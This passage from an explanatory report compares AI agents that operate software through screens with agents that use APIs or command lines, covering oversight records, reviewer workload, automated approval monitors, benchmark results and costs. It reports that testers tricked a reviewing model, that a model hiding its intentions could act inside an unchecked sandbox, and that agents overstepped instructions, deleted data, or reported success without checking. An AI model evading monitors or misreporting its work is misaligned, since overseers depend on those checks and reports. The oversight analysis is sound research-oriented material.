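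Wang and colleagues focus mainly on making software reliable for agents. They define the basic unit of such software as something an agent can execute "without human intervention", and they leave security, misuse and rule enforcement as open problems. They acknowledge that many systems will need to serve both people and agents.

The December 2025 essay proposes treating an agent as a separate user of the computer. The agent would have its own account, with explicit permissions for files, system functions and network access, and limits on the resources it could use. A program called a broker would pass the agent's requests to applications and keep a record of them. This would solve a problem with the shop's log, in which Dana's clicks and the agent's can look the same.

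*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of how developers train agents to use screens, predicts that agents will eventually have their own operating environments, with lasting identities, explicit permissions and action logs that people can audit. In the nearer term, it calls for standards for reporting an action's side effects, undoing actions and letting humans override agents. But it also notes that screens carry information that text-only environments lack, such as coloured warnings and disabled buttons, which can help an agent recover from mistakes. Developers would have to add that information to the structured interface deliberately.

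A June 2026 essay, *What Is the Best Way for AI to Control a Computer?*, suggests that agents write short programs that can use only a small set of operations. In its example, an agent using a general shell command can delete anything the shell can access. With an operation such as `deleteGeneratedPreview`, the application can check that the file is a preview from the current project, record the deletion and let the user undo it. Larger changes would go through a staging step, where software checks them before they take effect.

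The essay doesn't assume that people will read these programs. It argues that "no human needs to review every transient snippet" and compares the user to a passenger in a self-driving car, who cannot approve every turn of the wheel. Safety has to come from the narrow operations and automatic checks. That is a reasonable way to limit damage, but it gives up much of what people usually mean by oversight. The essay also admits that models know common shell commands far better than a new application's API, and that they may invent operations or need several attempts.

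*ceLLMate* offers a way to get some of these benefits while agents still use websites. When an agent clicks a button that changes something, the browser sends the site a request whose meaning is clear even if the click's is not. On GitLab, another site for developers, one such request adds a new security key to the user's account. Meng and colleagues built a browser extension that checks these requests against rules and blocks the ones that break them. The extension added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken. The main obstacle is that someone has to describe what each site's requests mean, and the researchers hope the sites will do this themselves.

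### Where calls are unclear or wrong

The argument for structured calls is strongest for well-designed operations such as `cancel_order`, but agents also use much vaguer ones. The MCP standard's own examples include `execute_sql`, a tool that accepts any query in SQL, the usual language for databases. The same tool could look up one customer or delete all of them, depending on the query, so an overseer who allowed it without reading the queries would have allowed both.

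Shell commands have the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents' tools range from simple commands to powerful shells, which makes it hard to check every route to the same operation. Counting calls can also mislead. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test of agents that combine screens with a command line, a shell call that performed several operations counted as one call, while each click counted separately. About half of GPT-6 Astra's recorded calls only observed the screen. A long trace may therefore contain fewer changes than a short one.

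MCP servers can label their tools, for example to mark an operation as destructive. An application could use these labels to decide when to ask for approval, but a server's developer could carelessly or dishonestly label a deletion as harmless. According to a March post on the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard treats all such labels as hints that applications should not trust by default.

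Many users would struggle to understand even an accurate call. In Shopify's example, the order appears as `gid://shopify/Order/148977776`, and Dana may not recognise that number from her order page. A readable title is optional for MCP tools. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the two essays present a test of whether ordinary users could follow a record of calls. Their arguments establish that administrators and software can do more with such a record, but the user who set the task still depends on someone to translate it.

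Schema checks also can't catch an input that is valid but wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) created such errors deliberately by changing one input after a model had written its call. The researchers replaced London with Manchester, substituted another patient's identifier or moved a date by 180 days, and all of these values fit the schema. The information that an agent receives can be wrong in the same way. *RITE* (2026), a test of online shopping agents, plants errors in tools' data that raise no alarm, such as one item swapped for a near-duplicate.

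An overseer is more likely to catch a wrong patient identifier in a tool call than in a series of clicks, because software can compare the identifier with the patient in the original request, if someone has saved that request.

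## Two arguments that the change of interface is not decisive

Both cases so far assume that agents will mostly stop using screens and that someone will look at whatever view or record remains. Some critics dispute the first assumption, expecting agents to keep using screens for much of their work because most websites will never offer another interface. Others dispute the second because they think overseers have far more to look at than they have attention for, in which case neither a screen nor a log helps much.

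### Websites that will never have an API

AI Engineer's *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* (2026) reports an industry conference talk in which Dhruv Batra made the case for screens. Batra co-founded Yutori, which makes a browser-operating model called Navigator, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

Batra agrees that an agent should use an API where a good one exists. Flight search services already accept a route and a date and return structured results, so an agent looking for a flight from Miami to Palma de Mallorca has no reason to click through a website. But he doubts that good APIs will become available across the "long tail", the huge number of websites that each have few visitors.

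One of his examples is a customer who wants to know which dishes at a restaurant are gluten-free. One restaurant shows its menu on the page as German text, which a model can read. Another has a button that leads to a PDF. A third has a gallery of menu pictures behind a link in Spanish. An API would need a list of dishes with dietary information, and the third restaurant may never have made one.

A supplier who wants to sell laptops to American schools has a harder version of the problem. Batra estimates there are 15,000 to 20,000 school districts. Some have a procurement portal, while others post scanned documents several menus deep. In his hardest example, the supplier has to file a freedom of information request. A coding agent could write an API for such a district, but the district would have to give it access, approve the result and change how its staff work. Batra thinks organisations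 that still send faxes won't do this on the AI industry's schedule.

An agent also cannot always avoid the screen by reading a page's code. In another of his examples, a shop's menu shows sold-out products in grey, but the menu's text does not contain the words "sold out" because a script works out the colour from the stock figures.

In his 2025 essay *Computer Use*, Yu Su argues that models that excelled at mathematics struggled with ordinary software because mathematics and code follow formal rules, whereas every website has its own. An "issue" on GitHub is a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. Some shops make customers log in before paying, and others let them create an account afterwards. People also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which approvals a purchase needs. Su calls the screen a "lossy rendering of a hidden program", whose rules the agent has to infer.

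The difficulty has shrunk since Su wrote, when agents completed 30 to 60% of mostly simple benchmark tasks. His economic argument has held up better. He expects much of the value of these agents to come from small jobs that people never get round to, such as claiming a minor refund or appealing against an insurer's decision. Many of these jobs are probably done through the kind of website Batra describes.

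Su's description of the screen also applies to human overseers. Dana, watching the order page, sees the same partial information as the agent. If cancelling an order also cancels a gift card that came with it, and the page doesn't show this, she won't find out by watching.

If Batra and Su are right, agents will continue to use both routes, calling an API where a service offers a usable one and working through the screen elsewhere, often within one task. Su's definition of a computer-use agent already includes both. Batra's Navigator combines them on a single page. It reads screenshots, but can also run code that fills in a whole form at once, then check the result in another screenshot.

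This prediction is about websites, but an overseer cares more about actions. If a few popular services with APIs handle most of what agents do, most actions could move off the screen even if most websites stay as they are. Neither Batra nor Su estimates the share of actions that would move. That share depends on whether the large services offer APIs, which some have commercial reasons to withhold.

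### Following one task across both routes

Suppose the warehouse has already given order 4472 to a small courier with a website but no API. Dana's agent cancels the order through the shop's API. It then opens the courier's website under Dana's login and clicks through the pages to stop the parcel.

The shop's log contains a clear call from the agent's key, but the courier's log contains a request from Dana's account, with a tracking number instead of an order number. An administrator who searches for 4472 will find the cancellation but may miss the parcel. If the agent stopped the wrong parcel, she'll have to find the right screenshot and match it to the courier's log by time.

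A mixture can therefore be harder to follow than either route alone. Dana would miss the cancellation if she watched only the browser, and would miss the courier if she read only the API calls. Even if Batra is right that screens will last, overseers still have to deal with machine-native records and join them to everything else.

Mixing routes can help too. When Navigator fills in a form with code and then takes a screenshot, the code shows what the agent tried to enter and the screenshot shows what appeared on the page. Together they make a better record than either alone, if someone keeps both.

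Batra also expects companies to sell browser agents as a service with its own API. A customer would send a task, many browsers on remote machines would do the clicking, and the service would return structured data. The customer's trace might then show only a single call in place of dozens of clicks. To find out what happened on the courier's website, Dana's company would have to ask the service for its records.

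### Twenty-eight hours of review for every hour of work

The argument about attention starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a company runs 50 agents, that each takes 200 actions an hour, and that a person needs ten seconds to review an action:

50 × 200 = 10,000 actions an hour

10,000 × 10 seconds = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The company would need 28 people reviewing without a pause. Ten seconds is also optimistic, since Dana would need longer just to look up both orders.

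If people reviewed a random 2% of the actions, they would look at 200 an hour, which would take about 33 minutes. One person could manage that, but 9,800 actions would go unseen. A single disastrous action, like the PocketOS deletion, would have a 98% chance of being among them. If ten of the hour's actions were harmful, the chance of the sample including at least one would be about 18%. Sampling works much better for common mistakes. If the agents got 5% of their actions wrong, the sample would include about ten errors, enough for the company to notice a problem. Reviewers would usually see these errors only after the actions had taken effect.

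Few people run agents on this scale by themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In a week in June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once. Inside the company, 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day, while at the 99th percentile they worked for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running day and night.

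A company can easily reach the numbers in the illustration. If 160 people each ran one agent for 2.5 hours of an eight-hour day, an average of 50 agents would be running at once.

Anthropic's staff already have more output than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' working hours outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same research that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. But *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026) points out that such a measure counts somebody who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck.

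### How often people approve, and how long agents run

Approval prompts are supposed to direct a person's attention to the actions that need it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

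A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid software testers one clearly dangerous command each, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

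Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

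Anthropic thinks that experienced users now step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but interruption counts don't include the problems people missed.

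Most unattended runs are short. The median turn in Anthropic's study took about 45 seconds, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a user's prompt set off about ten actions on average, though sometimes over 100. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

An analytics firm's later figures, which jellyfishresearch published in *AI Agent Autonomy*, put the same threshold at 94 minutes. In 83% of these very long turns, a person was active at most 30% of the time. Some agents were mostly waiting for other software. One spent over three hours on a job because an automated build and test process hadn't finished.

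AI companies have responded by having another model handle most approvals. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a separate model checks actions that could do real damage and blocks those it judges too risky. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

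OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, the same number that the 50 agents above take in an hour. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what an agent can reach. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and only three reached the user.

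These systems also miss things. In March, Anthropic's version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond their instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving actions it should have stopped. They add that a model which hides its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

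### What automation does to the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time, because working with agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. The idea goes back to "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge's article about people who supervise automated industrial processes. As machines take over the routine work, the operators get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing. They are then least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. These operators often had control rooms full of displays designed for them, so their trouble didn't come from having too little to look at.

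Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways this could happen with agents. Overseers who rarely do a task themselves lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If an agent is almost always right, overseers become less vigilant and more willing to accept its wrong suggestions. They also tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

Suppose Dana's agent has handled every duplicate order for a year. She may no longer remember that customers who order twice sometimes want a second item as a gift. When the agent asks whether to cancel order 4472, she already has its suggestion and has less reason to think of an alternative.

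Training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired overseer who accepts confident summaries will teach the next model to produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' accounts of their own work. Some Anthropic employees also worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. The company's usage data suggests such a loss would matter. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met the company's strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions with users of intermediate skill or better.

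Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the objection that better tools and fuller logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. No interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and errors that employers plant to check whether reviewers still notice them. A company could use all of these whether its agents worked through screens or APIs.

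### What a good record can do for a busy overseer

A clear record does not guarantee that anyone will read it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 code changes that agents wrote and projects accepted in May and June 2026. Reviewers can see every changed line on GitHub before a project accepts a change, yet 44.3% of these changes had no human reviewer there.

But people who can look at only a few actions need some way to choose them, and this makes the form of the record more important. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, only 0.8% of tool calls seemed to be irreversible, judging by a model's reading of each call. If that share and OpenAI's breakdown held for the 50 agents, an hour's work would look like this, again at ten seconds an action:

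| What people review | Actions | Review time | Actions no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 27 hours 47 minutes | 0 |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 2 hours | 9,280 |
| A random 2% | 200 | 33 minutes | 9,800 |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 13 minutes | 9,920 |
| Cases that a reviewing model passes on | 3 | 30 seconds | 9,997 |

Random sampling works with any kind of record. Software that picks out irreversible actions has to know what each action does before it happens, which is easier with named calls than with clicks. Anthropic's reviewing model relies on tool calls this way. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action.

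The few actions that reach a person then have to make sense to them. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans come up less often and leave more room for differences of taste, so the gap is not all due to presentation. Still, it shows that users of the same product can scrutinize its work closely when it asks them about that work at a level they care about.

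Current displays often fail to do this for people running several agents. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents running in separate terminal windows. The windows don't show how far each agent has got or how its work affects the others. Adomaitis suggests learning from strategy games, which let players oversee many units at once and zoom in where something needs attention.

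An overseer who relies on such a display also relies on the software that decides what needs attention. The PocketOS agent had guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging area. A filter that made the same mistake could have classed the deletion as routine and left it out of the display, along with thousands of other actions.

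## Whether leaving the screen makes agents cheaper and more reliable

Companies choose how their agents operate software mostly on cost and results, so the pressure to leave the screen depends on how much money a machine interface saves and whether the work still gets done. The measured saving varies widely. In *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, a test by Reflex, which makes tools for building web applications, an agent working on the screen used 45 times as many tokens as one that called an API. In office tests by Artificial Analysis, using the screen cost only two to three times as much as using code. Results on reliability depend heavily on whether the machine interface offers every operation the agent needs.

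### Why screens use more tokens

AI companies usually charge by the token, the unit in which they measure the text and images that a model reads or writes. A short English word is often a single token. The cost of a task is roughly:

cost = number of steps × tokens per step × price per token

Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so a full calculation works out the two separately and adds them.

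An agent working through a screen takes more steps and uses more tokens in each. A screenshot takes thousands of tokens, whereas an API can reply with a few lines of text. The screen also splits a job into smaller steps, so Dana's refund took about thirty screenshots on the screen but only a few calls through the API. An agent that writes a program to make its calls can save even more.

Screenshots also pile up. A model remembers earlier steps only if they are still in its context, so the harness sends old screenshots again along with each new one. Suppose that every step adds 2,000 tokens and the harness never drops anything. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, which after N steps comes to:

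2,000 × N × (N + 1) / 2

Ten steps would use 110,000 tokens and fifty steps would use 2.55 million, so five times as many steps would use about 23 times as many tokens.

Developers can limit this growth. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes an agent that discards its ten oldest screenshots whenever it has collected twenty. It can also send up to 16 clicks and keystrokes before it receives another screenshot. This makes the agent cheaper, but a reviewer may then have only one screenshot for 16 actions.

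Some of the steps are unnecessary. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 agents with solutions worked out by hand for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, the desktop test described earlier. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks required. The best one completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored 17.4% on the strictest measure, which also counted efficiency. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and some of that improvement should make screens cheaper to use.

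### A 45-fold difference on one task

Reflex built an admin panel for a small shop with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. Two agents each had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the customer's latest pending order as delivered. Both used the same model, Claude Sonnet. One took screenshots and clicked, using a browser-control tool, browser-use, while the other called the functions behind the panel's buttons.

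Both agents received the same six-sentence instruction. The API agent finished in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on. The other three were further down the page, and the screenshot contained no cue to look for them. A person watching the same window would also have seen only one review, so live supervision might not have caught the omission.

Reflex then wrote the screen agent a 14-step walkthrough that named the menu items, tabs and fields to use. With this help, it completed the task. The averages were:

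| | Claude Sonnet, screen | Claude Sonnet, API | Claude Haiku, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| Time | 1,003 seconds, about 17 minutes | 19.7 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 | 9,478 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 | 819 |

In the cost formula, the difference came from both step count and input per step. The screen agent took 6.6 times as many steps as the API agent and read 6.8 times as many input tokens in each (about 10,400 compared with 1,500), so it read about 45 times as many input tokens in total.

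The screen agent was also much less predictable. Its runs took 12 to 21 minutes and used 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens, while the API agent made the same eight calls every time. That regularity could help with oversight as well as budgeting, because an administrator who knows that a job takes eight calls can have software flag a run that takes twelve.

There are good reasons not to generalise the 45-fold figure. Reflex sells software that can generate API endpoints from an application's code, so it benefits from a result that favours APIs. It tested only one task on a small set of data, running the screen agent three times and the API agent five times. Someone also had to write instructions for the screen agent that the API agent did not need. Reflex counted only uncached input tokens, but many AI companies charge less for repeated input, so the difference in a customer's bill could be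 smaller.

Agents can already send several actions between screenshots, and some can fill in a whole form with code. Reflex therefore goes too far when it argues that better models will make each step cheaper but will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) tested phone agents that created their own tools to use alongside the screen. The tools reduced the average number of steps from 8.13 to 6.50. They also let agents look up useful context in some safety-critical tasks, such as earlier text messages that suggested illegal activity.

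### The same 440 tasks through both interfaces

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could finish the job on the screen and on the command line. It used 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including Audacity for sound editing, the LibreOffice office programs and the Chrome browser. Both kinds of agent received the same goal and the same starting files, and software checked the final state of the application in the same way for both.

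The command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop applications as sets of commands. They could use the shell to inspect files but had to make changes through the application's commands. Zhou and colleagues did not let them edit files directly with code, because they wanted to compare interfaces, not programming ability.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
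| Best on the screen, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 455.8 seconds |
| Best on the command line, GPT-5.5 | 48.2% | 188.1 seconds |
| The same command-line agent after repairs to the commands | 69.3% | 162.6 seconds |

Before the repairs, the screen agent passed more tasks even though it used an older model. The gap was wider when both agents used the same model. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of tasks on the screen and 24.3% on the command line, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%.

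Most of this deficit came from missing or faulty commands. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checking software tested. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the commands with the checkers' code and then fill the gaps. The agent's score rose to 69.3%, higher than the screen agent's. But the repairs used information about what the test would check, which a company building an ordinary interface would not have. Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound and do not claim that the repaired commands would work as well on new tasks.

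The repairs also did not help everywhere. Success on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for the screen agent. On spreadsheets it fell from 47.2% to 41.7%, compared with 61.1% for the screen agent. In Zotero and Obsidian, two programs for organising references and notes, it rose from 22.4% to 81.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 failures from the best agent of each kind. On the command line, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or did not behave as described. On the screen, 61.3% came from carrying out a sequence of steps wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation, and 38.7% from not finding the right control. When asked to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, but screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. In another task, screen agents used Audacity's menus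 to add four chapter labels to an audiobook, while command-line agents often left the project unchanged.

Both kinds of failure can be hard to notice. When a command did not show how an application worked, agents often guessed, and produced files that looked correct but broke one of the application's unstated rules. Screen agents sometimes completed a plausible series of clicks and reported success without checking that the file had saved.

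Clearer instructions helped less here than in Reflex's test. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 detailed directions for 176 tasks, including menu paths and the order of actions. The average time fell from 397.0 to 314.8 seconds, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing the menu paths saved time, but the agent could still misread the screen or lose track of what it had done.

### Commands that AI models build

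If missing commands are the main obstacle, AI models might be able to supply them. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, describe a system called ANIS that does this for desktop applications. ANIS queries the running application for the operations and settings it offers. An AI model drafts a command for each one, and ANIS tries it. ANIS then saves the file, reopens it and keeps the command only if its change is still there. Where possible, it also provides a command for reading each setting that an agent can change.

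Once agents are using the commands, ANIS looks for sequences that recur in at least three requests and serve the same purpose, and turns each into a single command. In QGIS, a program for making maps, one such command creates a print layout and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title, which previously took five operations.

Wu and colleagues tested ANIS on 368 tasks in eight applications. Agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 68.5% of the tasks with an average of 84,400 tokens when they used the applications' existing programming interfaces, and 74.5% with an average of 21,200 tokens when they used ANIS. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar improvement. An agent had three attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded, so a company that runs each job once should expect lower success rates.

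The comparison did not include an agent that used the screen, so it cannot show whether leaving the screen makes agents cheaper or more reliable. It does show that one machine interface can cost four times as much to use as another. In one QGIS task, an agent used 662,000 input tokens with an old version of the program and failed. The same agent succeeded with 36,000 using the newer version, which had clearer descriptions and an operation that did much of the work in one step. The failed attempt took no screenshots but used more input tokens than Reflex's screen agent did on average.

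Wu and colleagues also tested CLI-Anything, the tool Zhou and colleagues had used for their command-line agents. Its success rate was only 17.4%, and 98.7% of its failures came from missing commands. The disappointing command-line scores in the 440-task comparison may therefore reflect this tool's quality more than any weakness of command lines in general. ANIS did worse than the existing interface in FreeCAD, a design program whose operations depend on one another in complicated ways, where success fell from 96.8% to 77.4%.

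Agents also need to see the effects of their commands. When Wu and colleagues told agents not to use the commands that read an application's state, their success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% overall, and from 63.2% to 32.9% on spreadsheets. In one task, an agent without these commands had to turn a chair to face a table in a 3D scene. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees without knowing which way the chair faced. The application reported that the command had succeeded, but the chair ended up facing the wrong way.

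An overseer reading that trace would have seen a valid command and a successful result. Commands that read the state afterwards would give a reviewer something better to check, but an agent can still misinterpret what it reads. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the test. In 416 of them, the agent had independently read back the contents of its work.

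### Phone tasks that suit the command line

The choice of tasks can largely decide the result of a comparison. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Android phones, which developers can control with typed commands through the Android Debug Bridge. In their example, a screen agent took seven steps to delete a video from a folder, which included opening the Files app, finding the folder, searching for the video and confirming the deletion. A command-line agent listed the files, deleted the video and listed the files again to check.

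Gu and colleagues designed 45 types of task to show what the command line does well. Some required repeating an operation on many items, such as deleting every installation file in a folder. Others required combining information from several apps, such as checking whether anyone had sent a text during the previous day's meetings. A few involved looking up device settings that the researchers believed no app displayed, such as which apps had permission to use the phone's location.

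Command-line agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, and screen agents completed 22.2% to 33.3%. The command-line agents also needed fewer steps, averaging 10.7 compared with 18.6. The tasks are realistic, and earlier tests mostly left them out because those tests were built around the screen. But results on these tasks cannot show which route is better for typical daily phone use.

On two standard sets of phone tasks, the gap was much smaller. The best command-line agent scored 71.8% on AndroidWorld, compared with 69.3% for the best screen agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves. They averaged 15.2 and 15.5 steps, respectively. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks, the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%.

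Even these differences may have little to do with the interface. The best command-line agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the leading models of its time, while the screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models usually have. Gu and colleagues also gave the command-line agents special tools and a guide to working on Android.

Their hand-written solutions give a better idea of what the command line can do. Using only commands, people and AI models working together solved 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, in an average of 3.7 steps. Most of the other 13 involved tasks like taking a photo or copying details from a picture of a receipt. However, one of the agents' tools runs queries directly on an app's database, and it would be as vague to an overseer as the `execute_sql` tool discussed earlier.

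### Equal scores on the screen and through an API

Screen agents' unreliability used to be one of the main arguments for leaving the screen. *AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed agents that try APIs first because screen agents were often slow and unreliable. The argument has weakened as models have improved. By August 2026, Yutori's leaderboard listed three general-purpose models that completed more than 80% of OSWorld's tasks using only the screen.

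In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck compared the two routes using the same model, task inputs and operations for each. The tasks came from research competitions on understanding physical spaces and video. In one, the agent followed directions through a 3D scene, and in another it asked a guide for help finding its destination. In the other two, it had to mark an object or part of an object in a 3D scan or a video.

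The screen agent scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in two competitions, and the API agent scored 1.2 and 4.0 points higher in the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for both routes, and their tasks are very different from refunds and spreadsheets. They expect that efficiency may still differ between the routes. But their result fits well with the comparison of 440 desktop tasks. Agents did worse with a machine interface that lacked commands, and most of the difference disappeared when both interfaces offered the same operations.

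Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a test by the AI company NeoCognition, as evidence that the strongest agents do at least as well through screens as through APIs. They do not quote its figures for either method. NetEase's *Fable 5.1超越人类却贵了2.5倍，NeoCognition给Agent进公司算了笔账* (2026) describes the test, in which an agent joins the accounts department of a simulated construction company. The agent receives a staff handbook and six months of old bills, then processes 100 new ones in Odoo, a real business application. A supervisor comments on each bill during the first month and occasionally after that.

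Claude Fable 5.1 passed 72% of the bills and GPT-6 Astra 68%, compared with 51% for the best human tester. Claude Opus 5 passed 36%, although it was a few points behind Fable 5.1 on several other tests. Much of the difficulty came from the company's unwritten rules. Two bills with the same description could belong under different cost codes, and the agent had to work out the pattern from past bills. This may be why the interface mattered so little to the strongest agents, since using an API can prevent an agent from clicking the wrong box but doesn't help it work out which code the company would have chosen.

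Results are similar for office tasks. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the top models scored only two to three points higher with code tools than with screenshots. If scores are this close, a company has little reason besides cost and speed to prefer either route.

Small technical choices can matter more than whether an agent uses a screen or an API. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, changing the format in which the agent had to write its actions lowered the average score from 81.64 to 28.90, with the same model and the same 55 tasks. In one task, the agent wrote its coordinates in a form the software did not accept, and the run ended before it had done anything. Reflex had a similar problem with Claude Haiku, which could not produce the format that the browser tool required. Any comparison of screens with APIs also compares two pieces of harness software, and one may be better made.

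### When an interface pays for itself

An agent can use a machine interface only if someone has built one. The number of tasks needed to recover that expense is:

break-even number = cost of building the interface ÷ saving per task

Suppose that a model costs 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens. At these prices, Reflex's task would cost $2.22 on the screen and $0.05 through the API, a saving of $2.17. If a developer spent 80 hours on the interface at 75 dollars an hour, it would cost 6,000 dollars:

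6,000 ÷ 2.17 = about 2,760 tasks

A shop that did this job 20 times a day would recover the money in less than five months, but one that did it twice a week would need more than 26 years.

If token prices fell to a tenth of that level, the task would cost 22 cents on the screen and half a cent through the API. The screen would still be 44 times as expensive, but the API would save only 22 cents per task, so the shop would need about 27,600 tasks to break even. The ratio in Reflex's title could therefore stay the same while the reason to switch to the API almost disappeared.

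Customers can also save money by switching to a smaller model. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, could not complete Reflex's task on the screen. A later version, Claude Haiku 5.5, was among the models that lost no points to browser actions in Artificial Analysis's office tests.

But AI models are also making interfaces cheaper to build. ANIS took between 17 and 36 hours to generate commands for an application, with AI models doing the work. Reflex's plugin produced most of its API automatically, and the company needed only about thirty more lines of code to turn the result into convenient tools. Suppose that an AI model builds the shop's interface for 300 dollars in tokens, and a developer spends eight hours checking it for another 600:

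| How the shop gets its interface | Building cost | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes it, at the original token price | $6,000 | $2.17 | 2,760 |
| A developer writes it, at a tenth of that price | $6,000 | $0.22 | 27,600 |
| An AI model writes it, at the original token price | $900 | $2.17 | 410 |
| An AI model writes it, at a tenth of that price | $630 | $0.22 | 2,900 |

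The token price affects both the cost of building with AI and the saving per task. If tokens were the only expense, a fall in their price would reduce both by the same proportion and leave the break-even number unchanged. But the cost of human checking doesn't fall with the token price, so the break-even number rises. In the last row, checking accounts for 600 of the 630 dollars spent on building, and a shop that skipped it would break even after about 140 tasks.

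That creates an incentive to cut checks of the interface, which become the most obvious expense as everything else gets cheaper. A developer who checks the interface might find that `cancel_order` also cancels a gift card, or that a key for reading orders can delete them. Overseers depend on such checks when they set permissions or read a list of calls.

A company also pays for the time its employees spend waiting for an agent. If Dana earned 30 dollars an hour and had to wait, the 16 minutes that Reflex's API saved would be worth about 8 dollars, nearly four times the saving in tokens. Her time would be worth the same even if tokens became cheaper. If she did other work during those minutes, the delay would cost the shop little, but she would not be watching the agent.

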